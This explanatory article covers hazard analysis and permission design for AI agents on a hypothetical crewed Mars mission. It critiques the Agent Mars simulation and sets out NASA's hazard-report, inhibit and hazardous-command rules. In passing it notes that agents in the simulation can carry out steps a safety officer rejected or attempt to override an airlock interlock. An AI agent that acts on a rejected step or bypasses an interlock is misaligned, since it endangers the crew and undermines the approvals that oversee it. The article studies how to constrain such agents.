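# Hazard analysis for AI-directed crewed missions: deciding which actions across teams are permitted

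## What an AI-directed crewed mission is, and why permission to act matters

An AI-directed crewed mission is a spaceflight in which AI agents plan work or issue commands that people and equipment carry out, with the crew keeping some or all of the final authority. An AI agent here is a program built around an AI model that can use other software to change a schedule, drive a robot or open a switch. No such mission is publicly known to have flown, but space agencies are building parts of one, mainly because a crew near Mars cannot rely on Earth as every crew so far has.

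In hazard analysis, safety engineers work out how a system could get into a dangerous state and what must stay true to prevent it. On a mission with AI agents, the analysis gives a basis for deciding which of the agents' actions to permit, under which conditions and on whose authority.

### The staff on the ground

Astronauts are a small part of the organisation that runs their vehicle. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* that 15 to 20 systems experts monitor data, command the vehicle and oversee the crew's work from the front room of Mission Control in Houston. Specialists in other rooms bring the daytime network to more than 80 people. In *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, Wu counts 22 console disciplines and about 660 years of combined console experience.

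Here, "teams" means disciplines such as power, life support, communications and spacewalks, each with people who know the equipment and are responsible for it. On an AI-directed mission, each team might have its own agent, with a few astronauts supporting all of the agents.

Controllers do much of their work in real time. In *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025) describes how they guide the crew through procedures to catch errors, and monitor both telemetry (the stream of measurements from the vehicle) and the vehicle's automatic actions. When something breaks, they estimate how long the crew has before it matters and what the next worst failure would be. Vera adds that the written response procedures are "one failure deep", so controllers rely largely on their own judgment to handle combinations of failures.

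The approach of Boeing's Starliner capsule to the International Space Station in June 2024 shows why that judgment matters. Five thrusters failed during the flight. Controllers recovered four of them through a series of test firings while the crew manually held the capsule 200 metres from the station. By Wu's account, the capsule was then operating close to or outside its flight rules, the mission's pre-launch decisions about what to do in given situations.

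The space station averages 1.7 incidents a year that need urgent diagnosis, according to Wu, and 29 alarms a year of a class that calls for immediate action by crew or ground. At those rates, a three-year Mars mission would have about five urgent incidents and nearly ninety alarms, though this is only a rough estimate because a Mars ship would be a different and much newer vehicle. NASA's reference mission assumes a minimum crew of four. Wu reports that flight operations experts regard two years as the longest sensible training period, and four people could not master 22 disciplines between them in that time.

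### Why approval from Earth comes too late

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, a 2022 study from NASA's Langley Research Center, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the one-way delay along four possible trajectories. It peaked at 21 to 22 minutes on all four, and throughout a long stay at Mars, a crew would have a delay of 15 to 21 minutes. A question and its answer would take at least twice as long.

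Approval from Earth can arrive in time only if 2*d* + *g* is less than *T*, where *d* is the one-way delay, *g* is the time controllers need to reach a decision, and *T* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment when acting no longer helps. Even if controllers decide instantly, *T* must exceed 8 minutes when Mars is near and 44 minutes when it is far. The same limit applies whether the crew asks for approval or controllers spot the alarm in the telemetry, because the data must still travel to Earth and the reply must travel back.

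In April 2026, the crew of Artemis II, the first crewed flight toward the Moon since 1972, received a warning of a suspected cabin leak. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that it came 15 minutes before the engine burn that would take them out of Earth orbit. Crew and controllers checked the data together and found cabin pressures and temperatures normal, as Notebookcheck reported, and the burn went ahead. Flight director Judd Frieling later called the warning a "false indication", in remarks carried by JOE.ie. If the same warning had come near Mars, with a one-way signal delay of 15 minutes, Houston's first reply would have arrived 15 minutes after the scheduled ignition. Waiting for advice would have meant missing the burn, so the crew would have had to decide alone whether to burn with a possible leak or miss the burn because of a warning that might be false.

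Contact is also lost entirely when the Sun comes between the planets and disrupts radio links. McBrayer and colleagues found that every mission they modelled would lose contact for two to three weeks. A relay spacecraft placed well to one side of the Sun could carry signals around it, adding about five minutes each way. Crew members may also lose contact with one another. In the reference mission, two people land while two stay in orbit. For a sample landing site in the northern hemisphere, the orbiting ship would have the surface party in view for just under eight hours at a time, with gaps averaging almost seventeen hours. Other satellites might fill those gaps, but without them a commander in orbit could not approve an urgent action on the ground during one.

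Evidence on how people cope with this delay is limited. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025), an exploratory study of a 21-day simulated mission, found that controllers completed all of their tasks when communicating in real time, but 16.7% of them with a 20-minute one-way delay. Parisi and colleagues reviewed 22 experimental papers and found none that tested problem solving at the full 22-minute delay. The longest delay tested was five minutes, in four of the papers.

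Under Vera's plan, Earth handles everything that is not urgent, onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, and the crew deals with the rest. Earth can approve urgent actions only in advance, by agreeing on the conditions under which the crew or onboard systems may take them, so safety depends partly on the list of permitted actions.

Some workplaces on Earth share parts of this problem. Submarine crews, Antarctic wintering parties, offshore platform staff and nuclear plant operators have few people to spare in an emergency, and they work where specialist help may come late or where nobody can simply walk away. Their vital systems also depend on one another. For example, a submarine's air purification runs on the ship's power, and a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Wernher von Braun had already modelled a Mars expedition on Antarctic explorers and concluded, as Wu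 recounts, that it needed at least 70 people. The comparison is weakest on how quickly people can leave. A helicopter can usually reach a platform within hours, and when Russia worked on leaks aboard the space station in June 2026, NASA's crew sheltered in a docked capsule, as reported in Spaceflight Now's *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule* (2026). Vera estimates that the trip home from Mars takes about a year.

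### The basic terms, in one sleeping cabin

Suppose on an ordinary evening the batteries of a small habitat are lower than they should be before the night. The power team's AI agent saves energy by switching off a circuit that its records list as non-essential. That circuit also powers a fan that belongs to life support and draws air from a sleeping cabin through the carbon dioxide scrubber. A crew member is asleep in the cabin with the door shut.

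| Term | Meaning | In the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Control action | A command or decision by which a person or program changes the state of something it controls | The command that switches off the circuit |
| Cross-team action | An action by one team or its AI agent that changes equipment, resources or conditions on which another team depends | The same command, since life support depends on the circuit |
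| Loss | An outcome the mission must avoid, such as death, injury or loss of the habitat | Carbon dioxide injures or kills the sleeper |
| Hazard | A state of the system that, in bad enough surrounding conditions, leads to a loss | Someone is in a cabin with no air flowing to the scrubber |
| Safety constraint | A condition the system must keep so that a hazard does not arise | While anyone is in a cabin, its air flows through a working scrubber |

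The hazard begins well before the loss and may never lead to one, because carbon dioxide takes time to build up and the sleeper may wake with a headache or a colleague may open the door. Engineers treat the hazard as starting at the earlier point because the mission can control the fan but not whether the sleeper wakes.

No component failed in this story. The agent protected the batteries, which is its job, and the fan stopped because it had no power. At noon, with the cabin empty, the same command would have been harmless. Always letting the power agent switch off this circuit is therefore too loose a rule for the night, but forbidding it altogether would restrict the agent unnecessarily by day. The permission has to depend on who is in the cabin, which the power team has no reason of its own to track.

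### Messages, commands and approvals

Whether the agent "may" switch off the fan involves three different rights. The first is the right to send a message. The power agent can tell life support that the batteries are low, or ask it to use less power, but nothing in the cabin changes until someone acts on the request. The second is the right to command equipment, which lets the agent open the switch itself. The third is the right to approve a risk, which here means accepting, on behalf of the person asleep, that the cabin will have no moving air for an hour. Aboard ship, the commander would normally hold this third right, even though they may never operate a power switch.

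Mission Control separates the ability to send a command from the authority to approve it. A controller with a command ready to send must still wait for the flight director, known as FLIGHT. During a simulation described in Smithsonian's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2*, flight director Rick Henfling said, "Nothing happens in the room without FLIGHT's 'Go.'" For the burn that sent Artemis II to the Moon, NASA sought approval at a higher level by polling the mission management team, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026).

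Software can easily treat these rights as the same. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes AMAIA, an assistant that the French space agency CNES is developing for lunar and Martian bases. AMAIA finds and operates equipment through a standard interface that typically lists each tool's name, function, inputs and outputs. None of these fields records who may approve the tool's use. If nothing else in the system records this, an assistant is in effect permitted to use any tool it can call.

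Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, start from the opposite principle, that access to a capability does not give an agent the authority to use it. In their design from NASA Ames, a separate layer checks that each request is permitted, falls within operating limits and has any confirmation it needs, and the AI agent cannot confirm its own authority. This check is more important when several agents work together, because an agent permitted only to send messages could still get the fan switched off by asking a second agent that mistakes the request for an approval.

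### What AI does aboard crewed spacecraft in late 2026

So far, AI on crewed missions has done mostly clerical work. Li and Whittle's *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning* describes CIMON, a conversational assistant used on the International Space Station some years ago, and NASA's Callisto experiment, which tested a voice assistant that could handle questions about procedures without a link to Earth. In 2024 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a large language model on a computer aboard the station, which it believed to be the first in space. To answer a question, the model searched a store of instruction manuals and operational documents and then composed a plain-language reply from the results, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The team repeated this payload experiment four times with new queries, according to Via Satellite (2024). Booz Allen's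 *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space* presents the model as help for an astronaut and never a complete replacement. A successor, Space Llama, passed a test on the station in April 2025, according to Reim's *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station*.

The Russian crew of the International Space Station has had an AI model called GigaChat since November 2025. Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, one of the first two cosmonauts to use it, said after landing in July 2026 that AI on the station was still being tested and had yet to become a real assistant to the crew. He said developers would have to adapt it to the station's noise, its jargon and the crew's mixture of Russian and English (Sputnik, *俄宇航员：国际空间站上的人工智能系统尚未真正成为乘组的助手*, 2026). By late November GigaChat was preparing and processing crew reports, and the Russian space agency Roscosmos planned to turn it into a full offline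 assistant, according to *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026), also from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On the ground, NASA's Johnson Space Center is testing an offline assistant to help crews diagnose and treat illness, according to Tarre's *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (2026).

Prototypes go further. In a simulated habitat, AMAIA turns lights on and off, reads sensors and drives a rover on spoken or typed instructions. It can also schedule commands for later. Baron and colleagues give the example of asking it to turn off the fan in the engineering bay in twenty minutes. This resembles the sleeping cabin case, because the person giving the order knows the current state of the bay, which may have changed by the time the fan stops.

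The NASA Ames prototype comes closest to the arrangement such a mission would need. Its agent coordinates the crew, diagnostic software and an inspection robot in a scenario adapted from a false ammonia alarm on the space station. To gather information, the agent may propose actions from a fixed catalogue. The crew must authorise any action that changes the vehicle, except protective actions approved in advance. The demonstration ran from start to finish with a real robot, synthetic telemetry and a simulated ammonia reading. Lopez-Francos and colleagues claim only that the parts work together, and leave for future work the question of whether the system helps crews diagnose faults better.

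How much of Mission Control's job could pass to such systems is still a matter of judgment. For spacewalks, Li and Whittle rate the potential as high for tracking procedures, suit readings and consumables, and as medium for troubleshooting and for decisions on whether to go ahead. They base these ratings on the kind of knowledge each task requires, not on trials. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, identifies intelligence as the obstacle. That judgment dates from July 2026, and the field changes monthly. It also leaves out a more basic problem. None of these assistants has been in charge of power, air or a spacewalk with people aboard, so there is no operating record to show what one may safely do. Beyond Earth, AI has planned drives for an uncrewed Mars rover. AI agents have worked across the teams of a whole base only in simulations such as Agent Mars, whose designers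 wrote its list of permissions by hand.

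## A permission list written by hand: the Agent Mars simulation

A whitelist specifies what a system allows, and the system refuses or reroutes anything else. *Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) provides one for a simulated Mars base and measures how the base performed with and without it. The list has only eleven entries, so a reader can check every one.

The simulation runs on ChatGPT and has 93 agents: 71 human roles and 22 controllers of equipment such as the reactor, the airlock and the rovers. The agents are organized in seven layers. The top layer has a commander, an operations director, a safety and ethics officer and a liaison with Earth. The next five are mission operations (spacewalks, communications and logistics), health and welfare, infrastructure (life support, power, farming, maintenance and the processing of local resources), science, and data and AI. The equipment controllers form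 the bottom layer. The 71 human roles are closer in number to the Mission Control network in Houston than to a first crew of four.

Despite its name, the "AI group" in this base consists of four human roles: engineers for robot autonomy, computer vision, visualisation, and digital twins (running simulations of the base's power, water, heat and air). ChatGPT plays these engineers as it plays the geologists and surgeons, so the whitelist doesn't separate AI agents from people. It sets which roles may contact other teams directly, a decision the designers of an AI-directed mission would also have to make.

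### The routing rule

Let *u* be the agent sending a message and *v* the agent meant to receive it. *H* is the set of links that follow the chain of command, and *X* is the set of extra links that the whitelist opens. The router picks one of two paths:

| Condition | Path |
|---|---|
| (*u*, *v*) is in *H* or in *X* | *u* → *v* |
| (*u*, *v*) is in neither | *u* → *h* → *v*, where *h* is operations or command |

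A message goes directly if it follows the chain of command or runs between a whitelisted pair of groups. Otherwise it passes through the operations director or the commander. Wang calls the routing "strict" when the whitelist *X* is empty and "cross-layer" when it is in use. The router logs detours and each use of a shortcut.

The whole whitelist fits in two rows:

| Sending group | Groups it may contact directly |
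|---|---|
| Geology | AI, communications, laboratory |
| Biology, laboratory, communications, life support, power, local resources, farming, maintenance | AI |

Nine of the eleven pairs allow messages to the AI group. Each pair allows messages in one direction only, so a power engineer may write directly to a digital-twin engineer, but the answer must go back through operations or command unless the chain of command already links the two. The entries are also broad. The single entry for power and AI lets any of five power engineers contact any of four AI engineers about any subject, which makes twenty links.

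Wang says the shortcuts are for time-critical work and gives the example of geologists asking the AI group for help planning a path. The list omits several contacts that look at least as urgent. Power has no direct line to life support, and the spacewalk and medical groups appear nowhere on the list.

In the sleeping cabin case, the power agent's warning that it was about to cut a circuit would therefore reach life support through operations. The whitelist would not cover the command to cut the circuit, because no entry ends at a piece of equipment. Commands to equipment travel down the chain of command, which is open under both kinds of routing.

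### Unlisted messages still arrive

In computer security, a whitelist usually blocks whatever is not on it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *allowlist* as a documented list of specific elements that policy allows, and IEEE's explainer *Whitelists* adds that the system blocks everything else by default. Wang's routing rule never refuses a message. If two groups are not on the list, a message between them is still delivered, with one extra step.

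The list governs who can speak directly to whom, but not which physical acts the base permits. The extra step may still help, since an operations director who sees a dangerous request might object to it, and the log would help investigators afterwards. But the rule does not specify what the director should look for or require an approval before the message moves on. The safety and ethics officer can reject a step in a plan, but an agent can still carry it out, in which case the simulation records a violation.

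In a separate table, Wang assigns each of the 22 equipment controllers a primary operator and a backup. The table gives an automation engineer in life support, for instance, the controllers for air and water circulation, cabin pressure and alarms. Nothing in the table depends on the state of the base, such as whether anyone is asleep in a cabin when the operator uses a controller.

### The experiment

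Wang ran 13 scenarios, with 20 runs for each combination of settings. Wang varied both the routing and who was in charge. Under single leadership, the commander always leads. Under functional leadership, the operations director leads on an ordinary day, the commander in an emergency, and a geologist or biologist on a science trip.

The main comparison is between strict routing with a single leader and cross-layer routing with functional leadership. Switching from the first to the second cut the time for a science traverse, in which the agents plan a three-hour sampling trip by rover, from 61.2 to 29.8 seconds. The time for daily operations fell from 232.4 to 191.9 seconds, and for the emergency scenario only from 296.2 to 292.9 seconds. These figures measure computer time, including the wait for ChatGPT to answer over the network, not how long a crew would need.

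The traverse improved most because the whitelist allows direct contact for two consultations in its script. The geologists consult the AI group about navigation and the communications group about the radio link. Under strict routing, each consultation takes two hops instead of one, which would account for the two extra messages in Wang's results (seven under strict routing, five with the whitelist).

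The emergency begins with a voltage sag, a rising load on the carbon dioxide scrubbers and a faulty reading from a spacesuit. Because it involves power, life support and spacewalks at once, it is the scenario most like the problem of the sleeping cabin. Only 2% of messages used a shortcut the whitelist allowed, since most traffic already ran through operations and command, and the commander leads in an emergency under either kind of leadership.

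The headline comparison changes both the routing and the leader. With functional leadership in both conditions, cross-layer routing saves 28.2 seconds in daily operations. The change of leader accounts for the other 12.3 seconds.

### Two sets of results for the same settings

Wang also tested what happens when backup operators can take over equipment. That test used strict routing and, according to the paper's description of its defaults, functional leadership and shared memory. With takeover switched on, these settings match one row of the routing comparison, so the averages from the two tests should roughly agree, but in several scenarios they do not.

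| Average time in seconds | Strict, in the routing comparison | Strict, in the backup test | Cross-layer, in the routing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science traverse | 56.0 | 34.1 | 29.8 |
| Daily operations | 220.1 | 188.3 | 191.9 |
| Emergency response | 294.8 | 298.6 | 292.9 |

*All three columns use functional leadership.*

The whitelist's measured benefit depends on which strict results are used as the baseline. Cross-layer routing is faster in 12 of the 13 scenarios when compared with the strict results from the routing comparison. When compared with those from the backup test, it is slower in 8 of the 13, including daily operations, and its advantage in the science traverse shrinks from 26.2 seconds to 4.3 seconds.

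A slow network on one of the days could explain some of the gap in times, but not why the traverse took seven messages under strict routing in one table and five in the other. Assuming that the backup test really used a single leader would not explain the gap either, because the single-leader times are even further from that test's times.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two batches. Wang set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word each time and should make its answers repeatable. But in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini still gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at that setting. Such variation should scatter the message counts from run to run, however, and Wang's averages are exactly 7.00 and 5.00. A change in the program or its settings between the two batches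 seems more likely, though Wang reports none.

The claimed halving of the time for a science traverse is therefore not safe to rely on. Under the routing rule, a direct message does save a hop, but how much time that saves is unknown. Wang does not report the spread of the individual runs, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference of a few seconds is more than random variation.

### Failures and the overall score

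Wang concludes that the whitelist can cut the effort of coordination "without sacrificing reliability". The failure counts do look nearly the same under both routings. Under functional leadership they are identical in all 13 scenarios. The only difference in the routing comparison is in daily operations, where strict routing with a single leader averages 0.06 failures a run and the other settings average 0.05.

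Of the 52 failure averages in Wang's routing comparison, 41 cannot be right as printed. A failure count is a whole number, so an average over 20 runs has to be a multiple of 0.05. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) made this arithmetic a general check on published averages. Most of the 41 are printed as 0.01, which would mean one failure in about a hundred runs. Perhaps 0.01 stands in for zero, but as Brown and Heathers point out, the check cannot recover the true value behind a mistake it exposes.

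The definition of a failure is a bigger obstacle to using these results for safety. Wang's failure count adds together equipment that nobody is available to control, violations of a safety rule or constraint, and missing items in the plan that the agents were asked to produce. An attempt to override an airlock interlock counts the same as a missing section of the plan. The program recorded the three separately, but the tables give only the sum. The program checks the plan only by looking for the required sections, so a plan with a section on when to abort passes even if its abort limits are unsafe.

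The simulation also doesn't model continuous physics, such as gas building up in a cabin when a fan stops. If an agent shut off someone's air through an action that no listed rule forbade, the run would therefore show no problem.

Wang combines the measurements in an Agent Mars Performance Index, which runs from 0 to 1. With the default weights and constants it works out as

0.4 × 20/(*T* + 20) + 0.2 × 50/(*M* + 50) + 0.25 × 3/(*F* + 3) + 0.15 × 5/(*S* + 5)

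where *T* is the time in seconds, *M* the number of messages, *F* the number of failures and *S* the number of times a backup took over. A fifth term would penalise cross-layer traffic, but its default weight is zero, so heavier use of the shortcuts costs nothing.

Time has the largest weight in the score. In the science traverse, strict routing with a single leader scores 0.67, and cross-layer routing with functional leadership, which is faster, scores 0.74. If the faster arrangement had also caused one more failure in every run, which could be a bypassed safety interlock, it would still have scored higher, at 0.68.

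Wang scores the quality of the agents' work separately, as the share of required items they delivered minus a penalty λ for each constraint violation. The default λ is zero, so breaking a safety rule doesn't lower a plan's quality score. Wang is open about both defaults, and they are easy to change, but anyone comparing whitelists on safety would have to change them first.

Other settings do change the failure count. When Wang had the agents vote on proposals, with 60% needed to pass, average failures fell from 0.10 to 0.01 in the emergency but rose from 0.05 to 0.30 in daily operations. Voting involves more agents in a decision but adds no test of whether the action is safe, and these mixed results give no reason to treat a majority vote as approval.

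### Backup operators and the 1 − *p*² formula

Letting backups take over reduced failures the most. The average fell from 0.50 to 0.12 in daily operations and from 0.70 to 0.25 in the emergency. Much of this drop follows from the definitions, because equipment without an available operator counts as a failure, and a backup makes it more likely that an operator is available.

Wang also gives a formula for the benefit. If each of the two operators is unavailable with probability *p*, and their absences are independent, both are unavailable with probability *p*², so at least one can control the equipment with probability 1 − *p*². Wang doesn't state the value of *p* in the experiments. If *p* were 5%, for example, the probability that someone could control the equipment would be 99.75%.

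Independence is a strong assumption. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper on equipment reliability, says that a single shared cause typically accounts for a tenth of all failures, and that no number of backups can bring the risk below that floor. If the same fraction applies to Wang's operators, with *p* still at 5%, a shared cause removes both of them 0.5% of the time, and separate causes coincide another 0.2% of the time. The equipment then has no operator about 0.7% of the time, nearly three times the 0.25% the formula gives. With *p* at 1%, the figure would be about eleven times what the formula gives, so the formula understates the risk by a larger factor when the crew is more dependable.

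Absences among people on a base may well share a cause more often than machine failures do. Wang attributes absences to spacewalks, communications blackouts and illness. A blackout can cut off everyone in the same area, and one of Wang's scenarios opens with three crew members falling ill, at least one of them after a shared meal.

The roster also creates dependencies. One communications engineer is the primary operator of the relay satellite, another is the primary operator of the relay drone, and each is the other's backup. If both are absent, which has probability *p*², the base loses control of both relays. With four different people, the probability would be *p*⁴, or one in 160,000 instead of one in 400 when *p* is 5%. The spacewalk lead is also the primary operator of the airlock and may be outside when someone needs it. In life support, if one automation engineer fell sick, circulation,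 cabin pressure and alarms would pass to three different colleagues at once.

Even a correct value for the formula would show only whether somebody is in control, and in the sleeping cabin somebody controlled the circuit throughout.

### Lost and damaged messages

A takeover also depends on messages getting through, but Wang leaves lost messages, limited bandwidth and signal delay to future work. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, truncated and altered messages between language-model agents in more than 29,000 runs, though the tasks were web, software and office work. Agents that reported through a supervisor completed 3.2% of the tasks affected by a fault, compared with 53.0% when the agent doing the work also had a direct path to the agent making the decision.

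In the experiment, the second path carried a copy of the same evidence, so one lost message did no harm. Wang's shortcuts don't offer this protection, because a whitelisted message in Agent Mars takes the shortcut instead of the route through operations, and there is no copy if it fails. To gain the protection that Zhou and colleagues measured, Wang's router would have to send urgent messages by both routes.

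Truncated messages were the hardest to notice. Among failed runs with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partial content gave no immediate sign of a problem. An audit log that records only a message's sender, receiver and route would not show that the line about the sleeping crew member was missing.

### Where the list came from

Wang explains the purpose of the whitelist as a whole but gives no reason for most of its entries or for any of its omissions. For example, Wang names no danger that an engineer could cite for or against adding a line from power to life support. Anyone auditing the list against hazards would have to identify those hazards independently. Wang lists this as a limitation, describing the whitelist as "curated rather than derived from formal hazard analysis".

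## How crewed spaceflight sets limits: hazard reports, inhibits and flight rules

Engineers for the International Space Station work in the opposite order from Wang. They start with what could kill the crew or destroy the station, work out what must prevent it, and only then decide what people and computers may do. NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) sets the technical requirements for everything that goes to the station, from visiting spacecraft to hand tools.

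### The hazard report

Whoever supplies a piece of equipment also analyses its hazards, beginning while the design is still a concept. The outcome is a set of hazard reports, each the reviewed record of one hazard, its causes, its controls and the proof that the controls work. For each report, the supplier has to:

1. describe the hazard and classify the severity of its worst outcome
2. list the possible causes
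3. assign controls, which are features or practices that stop a cause from leading to harm
4. verify each control by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection
5. submit the report to a safety review panel for approval.

Step 4 is easy to do badly, because a test that engineers derive from the design can pass even when the design is wrong. NASA therefore recommends that people independent of the designers develop the verification and test whether the equipment does what it should in use. A control that fails its verification before flight doesn't count as a hazard control.

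The panel looks at a project several times. NASA's *Safety Review Process* (2015) sets out an early technical meeting, called Phase 0, followed by Phase I, II and III safety reviews, each with its own data requirements. By Phase I or II, the supplier should have identified any feature whose failure could cause serious harm. Later changes, including new configurations of equipment already in orbit, have their own review procedures.

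None of this helps with a hazard that nobody has listed. In *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, Morris and Massie draw on their work for Constellation, NASA's earlier programme to return people to the Moon. They warn against basing the analysis on component failures, because human error, design flaws and unwanted interactions can create a hazard while every part works normally. They are most concerned about shared systems such as power. A power cut may do little harm to the power equipment but leave a spacecraft unable to control which way it points. They therefore advise analysing a shared system through the functions that rely on it. STPA, a method that treats accidents as failures of control, takes this idea further. In the sleeping cabin, an analyst following this advice would start with the airflow and work back to the circuit.

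### Severity and failure tolerance

NASA sorts hazards into three classes, and the class determines how many things may go wrong before the worst outcome becomes possible.

| Class | Outcome | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Damage to station equipment whose loss is not itself a critical or catastrophic hazard; an injury that needs no medical help from a crewmate or flight surgeon | The design must prevent it |
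| Critical | A non-disabling injury or illness; loss of a major station item; loss of redundancy in a life-sustaining function, with one control left; loss of systems needed for essential logistics | No single failure or single operator error can cause it (two controls) |
| Catastrophic | A disabling or fatal injury or illness; loss of the station, a crew-carrying vehicle or a major ground facility | No combination of two failures, two operator errors, or one of each can cause it (three controls) |

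Marginal hazards do not require a panel-approved hazard report. For the other two classes, operator errors count the same as hardware failures.

The cabin hazard is catastrophic because the sleeper could die. Under NASA's definitions, the power agent may already have caused a critical hazard before anyone is in danger. If its command leaves the cabin's air supply with only one remaining control, that loss of redundancy is itself a critical hazard.

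A simplified report for the cabin, with invented controls, might contain these entries:

| Cause | Control | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| A fan motor fails | A second fan on a separate circuit | Stop one fan and measure the airflow |
| Someone switches off a fan's circuit | A lock that holds the switch closed while anyone is in the cabin | Send the command with the cabin occupied |
| Clothing blocks the duct that both fans use | A carbon dioxide alarm in the cabin | Expose the sensor to carbon dioxide |

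The report lists three controls, but a panel ought to send it back because the sleeper can die after only two failures, if clothing blocks the duct and the alarm fails. The design needs at least one more barrier against a blocked duct.

Controls also have to be independent, which NASA defines to mean that no single credible failure, event or environment can eliminate more than one of them.

NASA allows an exception where failure tolerance would make a design too complex or expensive to do its job. A module can't have two spare hulls, for example. Under "design for minimum risk", engineers rely instead on proven properties of the design, such as the margin between the load a part will carry and the load that would break it. NASA accepts this approach for structures, glass, pressure vessels, pressurised lines and fittings, pyrotechnic devices, critical mechanisms, material compatibility and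 flammability. However, for one type of removable pin with a history of failures, NASA doesn't accept the approach as equal to tolerating two failures. An AI agent seems unlikely to qualify this way, since engineers have no agreed measure of margin for an agent's decisions.

A supplier that can't meet a requirement may have to file a non-compliance report, and the station programme then decides whether to accept the increased risk.

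A separate requirement covers dependence on another team's equipment. Unless the supplier has negotiated a "critical service" with the station programme, its equipment must stay safe, without help from crew or ground, if station power is suddenly lost. If a hazard control relies on station power, the hazard report must identify that connection, and the combined system must meet the failure-tolerance requirement. The cabin fan relies on power, so under this system its hazard report would have named the circuit. The power team could not then have kept listing that circuit as non-essential in its records without contradicting an approved document.

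### Why procedures come last

When engineers choose controls, NASA wants them to work down an order of preference:

1. Design the hazard out, or failing that isolate it and tolerate failures.
2. Add automatic safety devices, such as a pressure relief valve or a thermostat that cuts the power.
3. Add warning devices, such as alarms, that leave enough time to respond.
4. Use operational controls: procedures first, then flight rules, then crew training.

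NASA ranks training low because it is difficult to verify reliably that the crew understands the intent of a control, and because crew members need regular practice to act before the hazard takes effect. Procedures and flight rules have a weaker version of the same problem, since they protect people only if someone follows them in time. The review panel rejects operational controls that are not feasible in practice.

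A prompt instruction telling an AI agent never to cut power to an occupied cabin belongs at the bottom of this order. The agent has to interpret it correctly every time, and engineers have no reliable way to verify that the agent understands the intent. A lock on the switch is two ranks higher and works regardless of what the agent concludes about the cabin.

### Must-work and must-not-work functions

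Suppose a habitat module has a valve that can vent its air to space as a last resort against fire. While people are inside, venting is a must-not-work function, because venting by accident or at the wrong moment is hazardous. Once they have sealed themselves in the next module and the fire is spreading, venting becomes a must-work function, and the hazard is that the valve fails to vent.

Engineers protect must-not-work functions with inhibits. An inhibit is a barrier, such as a switch or valve, that must be removed before a hazardous function can operate. They protect must-work functions with redundancy, so that another path remains when one fails. The two kinds of protection pull against each other. Assume, purely for illustration, that each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening in error and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking shut when the crew needs it, and that valves fail independently:

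| Arrangement | Vents by accident | Fails to vent in a fire |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three in a row, all of which must open | 1 in a billion | About 3 in 1,000 |
| Three side by side, any of which can vent | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Using three valves in series instead of one makes accidental venting a million times less likely, but it also triples the chance that the crew can't vent a burning module. A hazard report on accidental venting would show only the improvement, so the fire needs its own report, and someone has to read the two together.

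NASA doesn't let equipment depend on one of the station's data links for must-work functions, because a single failure could take the link down when a command has to get through. A mission near Mars would have the same reason not to make any urgent must-work function depend on a command from Earth.

### One agent with three inhibits

Like Wang's formula for backup operators, the figure of 1 in a billion for three valves in a row holds only if errors are independent. Suppose one AI agent commands all three valves and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the module is empty and on fire. If it makes that error, it opens all three valves, because that would be the correct response to a fire in an empty module. The chance of an accident is then back to about 1 in 1,000, and the second and third valves add almost no protection.

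The result does not depend much on the assumptions. If only a tenth of the agent's errors led it to open all three valves, the chance would still be about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 times the original figure. Giving each valve to a different agent may not help much if the agents run on the same model and read the same faulty sensor. If a second agent repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the chance that both err is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in a million for independent agents.

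NASA already has a rule for timers that hold off a hazardous function. If a single timer releases several inhibits, they are not independent, so NASA counts them as one. By the same reasoning, all the inhibits that one agent can remove should count as one. Keeping three controls against a catastrophic hazard would then mean letting the agent command only one inhibit and putting the others out of its reach, perhaps behind a hand-operated switch and a separate pressure sensor. That would slow down venting in a real fire, so the designers would have to check again that venting meets its must-work requirements.

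Human controllers in Houston can also command more than one inhibit, and NASA restricts how they do it. A command is "hazardous" if it can do any of the following:

- remove an inhibit to a hazardous function
- activate an unpowered hazardous system
- reduce safety-critical redundancy or failure tolerance
- create a hazardous condition
- control an actively safed system, such as a robot arm, during a period when it should be inactive.

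A command is labelled hazardous even if it is dangerous only in certain situations, so the power agent's command to cut the fan's circuit would carry the label at noon as well as at night. The command is still allowed, but the control centre has to put an extra guard on it so that no single slip can send it.

The restrictions also apply to strings of commands. Controllers may chain hazardous commands only if the system checks each one before sending it, and a string may remove no more than one inhibit to a hazardous function. They must confirm that each command succeeded before sending the next. An AI agent's plan is in practice a string of commands, often a long one, so these restrictions would apply to it with little change.

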